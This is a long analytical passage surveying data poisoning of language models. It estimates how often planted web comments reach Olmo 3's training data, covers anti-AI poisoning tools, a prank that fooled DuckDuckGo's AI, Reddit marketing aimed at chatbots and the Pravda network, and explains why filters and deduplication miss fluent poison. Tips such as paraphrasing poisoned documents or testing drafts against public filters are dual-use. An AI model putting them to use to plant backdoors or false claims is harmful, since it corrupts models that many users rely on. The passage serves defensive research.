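Wikipedia makes up only about 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the data behind the Olmo 3 models. Graf and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker could reach the rest by leaving comments on ordinary websites. They called their method HalfLife. It breaks the inclusion probability into three parts:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable).

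The vertical bar means "given that". The first factor is the chance that an outsider can add text to a page. The second is the chance that the text is still there after the crawler saves the page and a program extracts its main text. The third is the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters.

For the first factor, the team examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced the comments in the saved pages with planted questions and answers, and ran the altered pages through the text extractor and filters used for Olmo 3.

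| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page carries comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Each percentage applies only to what passed the stage before. The three filters together therefore keep

0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055, or 5.5%,

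and the inclusion probability is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

Deduplication made no difference, perhaps partly because the sample came from a single monthly archive and many copies come from the crawler revisiting a page in different months. The full Olmo 3 pipeline keeps the most recent near-duplicate, which would tend to favour the version with a new comment.

At 0.13%, the 250 documents that were enough for the gibberish backdoor would take

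250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000

attempts. This makes the attack sound more laborious than it is, because an "attempt" here means trying a randomly chosen page, and about 97% of those have no comments. An attacker would skip them. Counting only comments on pages that have a comment section gives

250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300.

Choosing pages in English would lower the number further, because the English filters rejected about 60% of the pages that reached them and a short comment can do little to change a page's language.

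The other filters judge whole pages, so a short comment barely changes the score of a long article. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more than the 5.5% for pages with planted ones. The team also had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had survived, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. Choosing the right pages therefore probably matters more than careful wording.

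### How many comments different attacks would need

The figure of 6,300 comments is questionable because it depends on counting a planted comment as equivalent to a document in the gibberish experiment. Those 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a planted comment has about 50. If the backdoor depends on the total amount of poisoned text rather than the number of documents, it would take 8,400 comments in the training set to supply the same 420,000 tokens. The experiments on poison counts did not vary document length, so they don't show which matters.

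Other attacks needed far more poison. The table applies the same inclusion probabilities to their results. Its last column counts comments on pages that have a comment section.

| Attack | Documents needed in the training set | Random pages tried | Comments posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish backdoor, if documents matter | 250 | 190,000 | 6,300 |
| Gibberish backdoor, if tokens matter | 8,400 | 6.5 million | 210,000 |
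| Shift of 11 points in company preference | 10,000 | 7.7 million | 250,000 |
| Agent backdoor with 92.7% success in 32 tries | 500,000 | 385 million | 13 million |

These are rough estimates. The company preference figure was measured before instruction tuning, which removed most of the shift. For the agent backdoor, 500,000 documents was the only amount tested with that trigger, so fewer might be enough. But those documents averaged about 200 tokens, so an attacker using short comments might need more of them.

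One person with commenting software could easily manage the first row. The last row would require commenting on about one in six of the pages with comments in a Common Crawl archive the size of August's, which would be very hard to do unnoticed.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this separately on pages that had already passed the filters. The claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of the rewritten documents, but random characters survived in only 1.2%. Accounting for rewriting raises the estimated number of random pages needed for the 250 gibberish documents from 190,000 to about 16 million, while the number needed for the natural-sounding claim rises by only about 50%.

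### Why advertisements fail

Graf and colleagues used the same analysis to check whether an attacker could plant text through advertising, and found that this route fails at the second factor because the text never reaches the crawler's output. Advertising otherwise looks like an even easier way to put text on other people's websites, since automated exchanges sell space on millions of pages and the site owner does not approve each advertisement.

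Researchers examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages. About 93% were empty placeholders, because Common Crawl's crawler does not run the code that fills them when a person opens the page in a browser. Most of the rest were signals that the researchers could not classify, a few were image banners, and none were text advertisements.

Some crawlers do run the code, so the team loaded 10,000 of the pages again in an automated browser. Most slots then filled, but about three-quarters of them displayed the advertisement in a separate frame from another site. Browsers keep such frames apart from the surrounding page for security, so the advertisement's words did not appear in the page's text. Another 5.6% contained text in the page itself, but advertisers had written none of it. Two-thirds of it was suggested search topics that Google shows when it has no advertisement,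 and the rest was stray code.

If any factor is zero, so is the product, and buying more advertisements does not help. The study left out sponsored articles, which a site publishes as part of its own content. A crawler would probably save those like any other article, but the attacker would have to persuade or pay each publisher.

### How far to trust the 0.13%

Graf and colleagues posted comments only on private test copies of WordPress, the software behind about 85% of the pages with comments, because posting on real websites could have harmed the sites and anyone training on them. They confirmed that the text came through the crawl and extraction, but the test copies had default settings and allowed anonymous comments.

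Real sites often have spam filters, moderators and posting limits, which aren't visible in a saved page. The analysis does not model them, so the share of pages where a stranger's comment would appear is probably lower than 3.4%. If these protections stopped nine out of ten comments, the attacker would need to post 63,000 comments instead of 6,300.

Many sites also require an account. In a separate count of comment systems, the team found forms that didn't require one on about 23% of the pages. If the same proportion holds for the pages in the main sample, an attacker without accounts would need to try about 850,000 random pages to get 250 documents into the training set. This is still within the range of 100,000 to 1 million pages that the researchers give for plausible inclusion probabilities.

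Another gap is that every page in the sample was already in a Common Crawl archive. A real attacker has to post first and hope the crawler returns while the comment is still up. Some pages will be missing from the next archive, which lowers the chance that the comment is included. This matters less when developers combine many archives, because the crawler then has several chances to save the comment.

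The filtering figures come only from the Olmo 3 pipeline. Commercial developers may use different crawlers and stricter filters. They may also remove all comments, which would reduce the inclusion probability for this route to zero but also discard useful discussion.

The estimate should therefore be read as an order of magnitude for one open pipeline, and it probably overstates the attacker's success. Direct evidence covers only part of the route. For example, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that propaganda close to state interests is already in Common Crawl, but a developer's filters may still remove it before training.

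### Attackers who post like spammers

Comment spammers have long used software that finds open forms and posts on thousands of sites. A targeted adversary can use the same software to post a different message and leave just as many comments.

An individual site owner has little chance of telling an attacker's comment from an ordinary one. If an attacker leaves one comment on each of 6,300 sites, each owner sees a short comment that prefers one product to another, which an honest reader or a company's marketing agency might have written. Only someone who can compare comments across many sites, such as a large comment platform or the developer who assembles the training set, can see the pattern. Even then, thousands of comments praising the same product may be ordinary advertising.

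A small number of posts does not show that the poster is innocent. Buying a few domains or making a handful of well-timed edits leaves little activity to notice, and the text may be more likely to reach the training set than thousands of comments would be. Volume mostly reflects the route someone has chosen and how much text they need to get through, so a commercial spammer and a targeted adversary can easily post the same amount.

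## Crowds and campaigns that push a shared message

Some groups combine features of both profiles. Like mass contributors, they have many members who need little skill, but someone in the group wants to change what AI systems output. The table lists five examples from 2025 and 2026.

| Group | What the members share | Who supplies the skill | What the evidence concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | A source of faulty code and text | One developer | Whether the text could enter a training set |
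| Nepenthes users | A program that generates endless pages | The program's author | Whether the text could enter a training set |
| The Reddit forum r/poisonai | A false story | Nobody; the posts are simple jokes | Retrieval |
| Peptide sellers on Reddit | A market, though each seller has its own product | Marketers, sometimes with bots | Retrieval |
| The Pravda network | Pro-Kremlin claims | The network's operators | Retrieval, and presence in Common Crawl |

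### Faulty code and endless pages

Poison Fountain is a web service that generates code and text with deliberate mistakes. Participating website owners forward requests from AI crawlers to the service, so the crawlers save faulty documents instead of ordinary pages. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes the founders' aim: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a wider movement that also hopes to make chatbots less useful. These activists intend harm, but they aren't targeted adversaries in the sense used here, because they aren't trying to make models behave in one particular way.

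One person, the developer, does most of the skilled work. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, a study of the project's Reddit forum, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that the developer had written 53.6% of the posts with a known author. Between February and June 2026, the developer announced 11 new versions of the generator, and each took effect on every participating site without any work by site owners.

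In January 2025, a developer released Nepenthes, a *tarpit*, which is a program that traps crawlers. Every page links to more pages that the program generates, so a crawler that follows the links never reaches the end. The text comes from a Markov chain, which picks each word based on what tends to follow the previous ones in some sample text. Short phrases look normal, but the page as a whole makes no sense.

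A tarpit's main purpose is to waste a crawler's time. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested this on Iocaine, a similar program, by crawling their own copy of it and an ordinary site with pages of the same size and the same number of links. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In the tarpit, it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests.

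Few opponents of AI try to poison text. A study of 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit forums found 3,312 that described action against AI, and 4.6% of these involved data poisoning. Tools that alter images to disrupt AI image generators were far more popular.

### What crawlers saved and filters kept

*Anti-AI in the Wild* also traced the tools' output into public archives. The researchers found eight web addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as sources of generated text, and checked every page that Common Crawl had saved from them between January and June 2026. Three of the eight had contributed:

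- **Nepenthes:** 495 distinct documents.
- **A blogger's home-made tarpit:** 55 distinct documents.
- **Poison Fountain:** 14 distinct documents.

The tools' developers ran all three sites. Common Crawl had no record of the one independent Poison Fountain site on the list. Another 4,353 documents came from two other sites that belong to Iocaine's developer and that nobody had disclosed on Reddit. These totals are tiny compared with the roughly 2 billion pages Common Crawl saves every month. But the activists mainly target commercial crawlers, whose operators don't publish what they save.

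At least one Nepenthes page reached FineWeb. Two archives from 2025 contained 36 Nepenthes pages in total. The researchers searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents drawn from those archives and found one of the 36.

To estimate how much would survive filtering, the team collected 2,000 documents from Poison Fountain, generated thousands of tarpit pages, and ran everything through copies of three public text pipelines. They also ran real web pages through the pipelines for comparison.

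| Text | Survives FineWeb | Survives C4 | Survives DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine pages | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

Poison Fountain's text passed two of the pipelines more often than unfiltered web pages did, but mainly because only 28.1% of those pages were in English. It passed much less often than pages already in FineWeb, which had been through similar filters. Technical documentation is a fairer comparison, because most of Poison Fountain's text imitates it. None of the pipelines removed text for being wrong. Most of the imitation documentation they removed failed a single rule, which requires most words to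 contain a letter, and real documentation failed that rule even more often.

The results for code were clearer. StarCoder2, a public pipeline for source code, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Human annotators found mistakes in 66.5% of a sample of the poisoned code before filtering and 65.2% of what remained after, so the filters did almost nothing to separate faulty code from sound code. However, StarCoder2 collects code from software repositories, not web pages, so Poison Fountain's code would enter the pipeline only if someone uploaded it to a repository.

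Whether the tarpit pages passed FineWeb's filters depended heavily on their layout. The home-made tarpit's pages passed 69.1% of the time. When the researchers rebuilt that format and changed one feature at a time, the pass rate ranged from zero to 91.9%, although the text was meaningless in every version.

The team did not train a model on any of this material, so their results show that it can reach a training set but not how it would affect a model trained on it.

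### The dilution argument

Many people think it would do nothing. The software developer Xe Iaso, who wrote a popular program for keeping AI crawlers off websites, has compared poisoning to urinating in the sea. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. One person's text is a tiny share of a training set.
2. The effect of text on a model depends on its share of the training set.
3. So one person's text has almost no effect, and poisoning is futile.

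One person can usually contribute only a tiny share of the training data. Even someone who uses software to post comments on thousands of sites adds very little to a dataset of several trillion tokens.

The 250-document result contradicts the second premise, but only for backdoors, in which a trigger sets off one particular response. The responses were gibberish, a switch to German and, in fine-tuning, compliance with harmful requests.

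The premise holds up much better for general damage, which follows the power law described earlier and so shrinks when developers add clean text. False claims probably fall in between, because they may have to compete with honest text on the same subject.

Iaso's comparison assumes that everything mixes evenly, as it eventually does in the sea. That is roughly true of junk, but the rest of the training set doesn't dilute a backdoor because it doesn't contain the backdoor's trigger.

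Poison Fountain differs from the attack behind the 250-document result, which its supporters cite as evidence that a small group can succeed. Those 250 documents all taught the model to respond to the same trigger in the same way. Poison Fountain generates a new document for each request, with different mistakes. One document reverses a condition in a program, another calls a function that doesn't exist, and a third reports on a baseball team that nobody has heard of. A model trained on all three has no common trigger or response to learn.

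The estimate for general damage is therefore the better guide to Poison Fountain's prospects. By the rough calculation given earlier, raising perplexity by 1% in a model trained on 260 billion tokens would take about 1.5 million documents. Common Crawl captured 14 documents from Poison Fountain in six months. Even if all 14 had shared a trigger, they would have been far too few to create a backdoor, since 100 documents were not enough for the gibberish one.

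Poison Fountain could be more effective than this suggests, because a single generator writes all the documents. If the generator tends to break the same kind of program in the same way, the documents will push a model toward the same error, even though nobody planned it. The training data would still contain an enormous amount of working code, which could counteract that error.

A tarpit's main purpose is to waste a crawler's requests, and the dilution argument doesn't apply to that purpose. A crawler that makes 1,500 requests in a maze has wasted them, however large the training set is.

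### How rare the signal is

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) gives a theory of when a group can steer a model through the data its members contribute. The researchers had in mind freelancers on a job platform that sorts them with a classifier, and they regard the freelancers' aims as legitimate. The same mathematics applies to groups with worse intentions.

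Suppose a share α of the people in a data set belong to the group. The classifier then learns from the mixture

αP\* + (1 − α)P₀,

where P\* is the group's data and P₀ is everyone else's. This is Huber's contamination model again, with α as the poison rate. Each member adds a *signal* to their example, such as an unusual symbol in a résumé, and gives the example a label that the group has agreed on, such as "web developer". The group succeeds if the trained classifier gives that label to new résumés with the signal.

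Success depends on two more quantities. The first, ξ, is the share of honest examples that already contain the signal, so a rare signal has a small ξ. The second, Δ, measures how strongly those honest examples favour a different label, and is at most 1. For the best possible classifier,

success rate ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ.

The formula holds because the best classifier gives each résumé the label that most often goes with it in the training data. The group therefore gets its chosen label whenever its own weight on that résumé, α × P\*(x), exceeds the largest lead that honest data could give another label, (1 − α) × Δ × P₀(x). It can fail only where the ratio of the second quantity to the first is at least 1. Because this ratio is never negative, the share of the group's résumés where it reaches 1 cannot exceed its average over those résumés, which is at most ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ.

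Suppose a group wants at least 90% success on a dataset of 25,000 résumés. In the worst case for the honest data, Δ = 1, and the formula guarantees this level of success once α reaches ξ/(0.1 + ξ).

| Share of honest résumés with the signal (ξ) | Share the group needs (α) | Résumés the group needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 0.4% | 100 |
| 1% | 9.1% | 2,270 |
| 10% | 50% | 12,500 |

A very small group can be guaranteed success if its signal is rare, but a group with a common signal must at least match everyone else in number to have that guarantee. Smaller groups may also succeed.

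The same formula explains how a theory stated in shares can agree with experimental results stated in counts. In the first row, about 10 honest résumés contain the signal. If the data set grows to 25 million résumés but still only about 10 honest ones contain the signal, ξ and the share the group needs both shrink by a factor of a thousand, so the group still needs about 100 résumés. More data protects the classifier only if it includes more honest examples of the signal.

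Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 real résumés from freelancers, using a small language model that predicted each person's skills. Their signal was a symbol that nobody else had used. When the group changed both text and labels, it succeeded consistently with fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés. Under the formula, a single résumé would have been enough with ξ at zero, so a real model also needs some minimum repetition.

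Members who could change only the text were less effective. They had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the target label, and they still couldn't reliably make that label the model's top prediction. When the researchers replaced some of the honest labels with random ones, the group needed fewer members, because random labels follow no consistent pattern and so competed less with the group's signal.

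The theory is about classifiers and applies only loosely to chatbots. Still, Poison Fountain's documents have neither the shared signal nor the shared response that the theory describes, so recruiting more websites increases α without giving the model anything consistent to learn.

Groups can also interfere with each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the theory to several groups and adds together the sizes of those that want the same label. Groups that use the same signal for different labels compete. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) derives guarantees for data sets of limited size, with a term for interference between groups. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) found in *Crowding Out the Noise* that groups had less influence under differentially private training, which limits how far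 any one example can move the model and adds random noise to each step.

Hardt and colleagues also consider why anyone would join. Suppose that membership costs c, that the group achieves success S, and that outsiders get a fraction γ of the benefit for free. Joining pays only if S − c is greater than γS, which means

S > c/(1 − γ).

If c is 0.1 and γ is 0.8, joining is worthwhile only if the group already succeeds more than half the time. At γ = 0.95, the required success rate would be 200%, so self-interest alone never justifies joining. Activists who want worse chatbots are close to this situation, because everyone gets the worse chatbot whether or not they helped. These activists have to rely on conviction or amusement, and on making it easy to take part, as Poison Fountain does. A company that promotes its own product keeps most of the benefit, so it has a much stronger reason to make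 the effort.

### A joke about rabies

DuckDuckGo falsely reported Donald Trump's death after many members of r/poisonai took up the same joke in June 2026. One post, which AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reproduces, claimed that Trump had died of rabies on 7 June after his vice president, JD Vance, bit him. It also gave Vance's age as 205.

*DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) reported the false answer on 25 June, 18 days after the supposed death. It lists the models behind DuckDuckGo's tool, which came from Anthropic, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The story was almost certainly too recent for any of them to have learned it in training, so the tool must have found it online.

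Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) reports that a fake news site, which seemed to run largely on AI, had repeated the forum's story. A search could therefore turn up two apparently separate sources, which may have made the joke look better supported than it was.

The pranksters used a very rare signal, which is one of the advantages in Hardt and colleagues' theory. Almost nobody had written about Trump and rabies before, so a search for the two together would find mostly jokes. This advantage faded as the prank became famous, because news reports mention the same names and disease but say the story is false. Future crawlers will be able to collect these reports alongside the original posts.

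Reddit took no action against the forum. A spokesperson told AdNews that r/poisonai is "clearly satire" and so wouldn't generally count as misleading under the company's policy. This rule makes sense for human readers, who can tell that Vance isn't 205.

### Sellers on Reddit

Companies have a better reason than pranksters to repeat a message. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) reports that Reddit is one of the sources chatbots cite most often. Marketers therefore write posts there for chatbots to find, a practice they call AI-engine optimisation.

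In June 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and some companies sell them for uses that regulators have not approved. The moderators blamed companies that were posting covertly to influence chatbots, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*.

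A moderator later described one suspected case to 404 Media, which reported it in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. Someone asked for advice about cholesterol and included screenshots from an app for tracking peptide doses. After others had replied, the person edited the post to add a link to the app. The moderator believed that the app's makers had written the post and used bots for some of the comments. This is one moderator's judgement, and it doesn't show that any chatbot later recommended the app.

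A simulation provides better evidence that such posts can work. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied AI agents that search the web and write reports. They altered pages before they reached the agent, without posting anything online. Adding as few as 13 words to a single popular page was sometimes enough. On the topics they tested, agents retrieved the added text in 57% to 76% of runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of reports. In one example, an agent recommended a dating app that didn't exist.

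One page can have this much influence because agents return to the same few pages for related questions. Excluding all pages that the public can write on stopped the attack but made the reports worse. Simple checks for suspicious text did not reliably find the added words. These words can look genuine, since an honest diner might also end a comment by naming a favourite restaurant.

*Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026) describes a marketing experiment on Reddit itself by Tousseyn's company, which sells software for tracking brands in AI search. The company set up four forums and filled them with 240 posts and artificial activity. AI systems cited the forums 474 times. Reddit then removed all four for manipulation, and the citations disappeared. These are the company's own figures.

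The ban could not remove copies of the posts that a crawler had already saved, and those copies could still have influenced a model through training. None of these cases tests whether that happens. Graf and colleagues' experiment suggests that enough praise for one company can shift a base model's preferences, but it had only one attacker per pair of companies. If ten peptide sellers each post the same amount in answer to the same question, each supplies a tenth of the planted text. Their posts all push the model towards peptides but largely cancel out on the choice of brand.

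### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that uses AI tools to help publish millions of pro-Kremlin articles. By most accounts, few people visit the sites. The Digital Forensic Research Lab, an American group that investigates influence campaigns, thinks they are almost certainly meant to shape what chatbots say. Earlier investigations found chatbots drawing on Pravda pages through web search. Lawfare describes a broader pattern of state propaganda outlets that imitate legitimate news sites and write for search engines.

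In April 2026, DFRLab looked for evidence that AI models were being trained on the network's articles. It found 37 articles from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl's archives from November 2024 and about 40,000 in those from a year later. It couldn't test whether a model had learned from them, because the best available model for the test, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, has training data that ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

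The researchers used older propaganda instead. They gave the model the opening sentence of a January 2023 article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model continued the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times during 2023. The model also reproduced a Chinese state broadcaster's press release about a documentary.

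Two other campaigns left less of a trace:

- **Doppelgänger**, a Russian operation, had nearly 10,000 pages in Common Crawl from one of its sites, but the model could not reproduce any of the articles the researchers tried.
- **Glassbridge**, a network of Chinese public-relations firms, built many of its sites so that the text appears only after a browser runs the page's code. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run that code, so it saved empty pages. It did save the text of paid press releases on Glassbridge sites, which don't depend on such code.

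A model is very unlikely to reproduce a long article by chance, so the RT test is strong evidence that the text was in Llama's training data. It is much weaker evidence that the model repeats the article's claims as fact, because a model that can finish an article from its first sentence may still answer accurately when a user asks about the laboratories. A model can also learn from a text without being able to recite it, so the Doppelgänger result doesn't rule out that the campaign influenced the model.

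DFRLab thinks the 40,000 Pravda articles will almost certainly skew future models, citing the 250-document result. The evidence doesn't justify that much confidence. Those 250 documents trained models to respond to a trigger, whereas Pravda's articles contain no trigger and cover many different stories. Filters will also remove some of the articles, and if they survived at Olmo 3's average rate of about one web document in eighty, about 500 would remain. Because the articles share a slant, their effects could still add up, unlike those of Poison Fountain's varied bugs.

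Critics of the idea that Russia has deliberately "groomed" chatbots argue that a chatbot repeats a Pravda article because hardly anyone else has written about the subject, and that it would rarely do so where reliable reporting is plentiful. Fifty Pravda pages would make up 0.025% of the pages on a subject with 200,000 reliable pages, but 83% on a subject with only 10.

The two explanations are compatible, since a propagandist can look for subjects that others neglect. DFRLab suggests that the laboratory story could have an outsized influence because so few non-Russian outlets covered it. But the explanations imply different effects of volume. If flooding the web were enough by itself, the network's growth from 37 archived articles to 40,000 should make models repeat its claims even on well-covered subjects. If scarcity is what matters, answers on those subjects should barely change, while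 answers on neglected subjects get worse. Researchers could test this by comparing models trained before and after November 2024, with web search switched off.

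## Defences against vandalism and spam when the attacker is targeted

Developers and website volunteers already remove most of the web's junk before a model trains on it. Their methods can also stop a targeted adversary, but only if the adversary's text has the features used to identify junk.

| Defence | Signal it uses | Junk with that signal | A careful attacker's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality filter | Wording unlike a set of good examples | Sales pages, word lists | Reads like the good examples |
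| Perplexity filter | Text that a language model predicts badly | Gibberish, garbled characters | Fluent, so easy to predict |
| Duplicate removal | Shared wording | Copied advertisements | Repeats a message in new words |
| Site blocklist | Known bad addresses | Spam and adult sites | Sits on a respectable site |
| Volunteer patrol | Edits that look wrong to a program or person | Insults, deleted paragraphs | Plausible, on a subject few editors know |
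| Rewriting by a model | None; the model keeps the meaning and changes the words | Broken prose, stray symbols | Has a meaning to keep |
| Benchmark tests | Lower average scores | Heavy contamination | Affects too few questions to move the average |

### Quality filters

Many quality filters use fastText, a classifier small enough to run on billions of pages. It stores a list of numbers for each word, averages the lists over the whole document, and turns the result into a score between 0 and 1:

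score = σ(w · x̄ + b).

Here x̄ is the average, w and b are values learned from examples of good and ordinary pages, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Each word raises or lowers the score a little, wherever it appears in the document.

Filters that score text by its individual words work on spam because spammers use distinctive words. But they give "Citroën cars are more reliable than Renault cars" the same score if the two names are swapped, because both versions contain the same words. Some filters also count pairs of neighbouring words and may score the two versions slightly differently, but the difference doesn't depend on which claim is true.

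Larger models can judge prose more finely. The filter in *CuraWeb* scores writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and drops any document that falls short on one of them. This reduced 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a project to build Portuguese language models, used a 32-billion-parameter model to grade 700,000 documents for educational value and toxicity, then trained small classifiers to imitate the grades. A clear, complete and polite paragraph scores well on all these criteria even if its central claim is false.

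Poison Fountain's faulty text scored higher than genuine web pages on some of these filters. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that a classifier for educational value gave it a higher average score than pages already in FineWeb. The classifier behind DCLM-baseline, a strictly filtered public dataset, scored 42.6% of the faulty text above the cutoff, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English web pages. The rest of that pipeline still removed nearly all of the faulty text, but because of its formatting rather than its errors.

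Asking a language model to look for mistakes isn't yet a dependable alternative. The same team gave six models the instructions its human annotators had used to find errors in Poison Fountain's output. The models' agreement with the humans ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The humans' agreement with one another was 0.92.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter runs each document through a language model and discards those the model predicts badly. *LegalOne* (2026), which introduces a family of Chinese legal models, used a perplexity cutoff of 30 because documents above it were often noisy or unlike the desired text.

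This should work very well on gibberish. Suppose half of a document is ordinary prose with a perplexity of 20 and the other half is random tokens with a perplexity of 50,000. Perplexity averages on a logarithmic scale, so the whole document scores

√(20 × 50,000) = 1,000,

far above any sensible cutoff. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' main experiment had roughly this form. A developer with a perplexity filter would probably have removed nearly all of them, which is a good reason not to treat 250 as the number of documents an attacker needs in practice.

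A false statement barely affects the score. If one word on a 1,000-token page is a thousand times less likely than the true one, the logarithm of the perplexity rises by

ln 1,000 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.007,

which takes a perplexity of 20 to about 20.14. Even gibberish can get through if there is little of it. Fifty random tokens at the end of a 1,000-token article would raise its perplexity from 20 to about 29, just under the cutoff that *LegalOne* uses.

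Poisoned text written by a language model can be easier to predict than ordinary text. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), a study of instruction-tuning data, biased answers had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for ordinary ones. Making a perplexity filter stricter would therefore tend to remove the ordinary answers first.

Many developers don't use this filter. The public pipelines that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues reproduced leave it out. One reason may be that model-based filters take far more time and computing power than simple rules, as *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) notes.

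### Duplicate removal

Near-duplicates are harder to find than exact copies. The usual method, MinHash, splits each document into overlapping runs of a few words. The similarity of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the total number of distinct runs across both.

Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take too long. The program therefore assigns a random number to every possible run and keeps only the smallest number in each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number is exactly s. The program repeats this with many sets of random numbers and sorts the results into groups. If it uses 14 groups of 8, and treats two documents as duplicates when all 8 numbers match in at least one group, the chance of a match is

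1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

| Similarity of the two documents | Chance that the program treats them as duplicates |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.96% |
| 75% | 77% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 0.004% |

If a spammer changes only the product name in a long advertisement, the copies fall near the top of this table. Two people who praise the same car in their own words produce documents that fall below the bottom row, because they share almost no sequences of several words.

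Duplicate removal stops an attacker who copies one document 250 times, but a language model can easily write 250 different versions. Hu and colleagues spread their poisoned documents over thousands of topics and dozens of writing styles, and these varied documents produced the strongest agent backdoor.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied pages that Common Crawl saved from anti-AI tools and found that deduplication would remove most of the 179 captures from a home-made tarpit, which reused a small pool of pages. It would remove only 16 of the 525 captures from Nepenthes and Poison Fountain, which generate new text for each address or request.

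Comments are hard to remove by deduplication even when they are identical. A comment of 37.5 words changes a long article so little that two different articles with the same comment still look different. It is also much shorter than the 500-byte repeated passages that the Olmo 3 pipeline removes.

### Blocklists and volunteers

Blocklists exclude pages by their address. *AICC* (2025), which describes a dataset built with a new text extractor, includes lists of banned sites and keywords in its filtering. This works on spam because a spam site rarely contains anything worth keeping. But if an attacker posts a comment about a car's reliability on a respectable car blog, the comment has the blog's address and need not contain any banned words. Filters that favour pages with many incoming links have the same weakness.

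Blocklists work against an attacker who publishes from their own sites, once someone has identified those sites. For example, a developer could exclude the known addresses of the Pravda network, but this would not exclude other websites that repeat its stories.

Volunteer patrol is the only one of these defences in which a person who knows the subject may check whether a claim is true. Bots such as ClueBot NG remove the most obvious vandalism, which leaves editors more time to look for plausible falsehoods. Most of the web has no such volunteers, and where they do exist, patrol is weakest on obscure subjects, where nobody may recognise the error, and against edits timed for a data dump.

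### What 99% recall leaves behind

Even a filter that recognises poison may not catch enough of it. Suppose an attacker gets 25,000 documents as far as a filter that catches 99% of bad documents (99% recall). The number left is

25,000 × (1 − 0.99) = 250,

which was enough for the gibberish backdoor in every model that Souly and colleagues tested. Getting down to 100 documents, at which the attack failed, would take a recall of 99.6%.

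The same filter would remove almost all the harm from random junk. Under Halder and colleagues' power law, junk that would have raised perplexity by 10% without the filter would raise it by only 0.1% with the filter if the exponent is 1, and by 1% if it is 0.5.

Hu and colleagues conclude that filters against their attack "need to have near-perfect recall". That is right for an attacker who can submit far more documents than the attack needs, but a filter with imperfect recall still increases the number the attacker has to submit. To get n documents past a filter with recall r, an attacker has to submit n/(1 − r). If 250 documents must get through, the attacker has to submit 25,000 at 99% recall and 250,000 at 99.9%. For the agent backdoor that used about 500,000 documents, 99% recall would raise the requirement to about 50 million.

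The calculation also assumes that the filter catches the attacker's documents as often as other bad ones, but a filter with 99% recall overall might catch all the gibberish and miss every document that is fluent but false. An attacker who can test drafts on a public filter would submit only those that pass, and might then need hardly more than 250 documents.

Developers can catch more poisoned text by discarding anything slightly suspicious, but they also lose clean text. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) measured this trade-off on text planted for retrieval rather than training. A perplexity test that caught 80% of the poison written by a Llama model also flagged 60% of the clean text. The test did little better than guessing on poison written by GPT-4o. If the scores of clean and poisoned text both follow bell curves of the same width, the Llama result implies that catching 99% of the poison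 would require discarding about 95% of the clean text.

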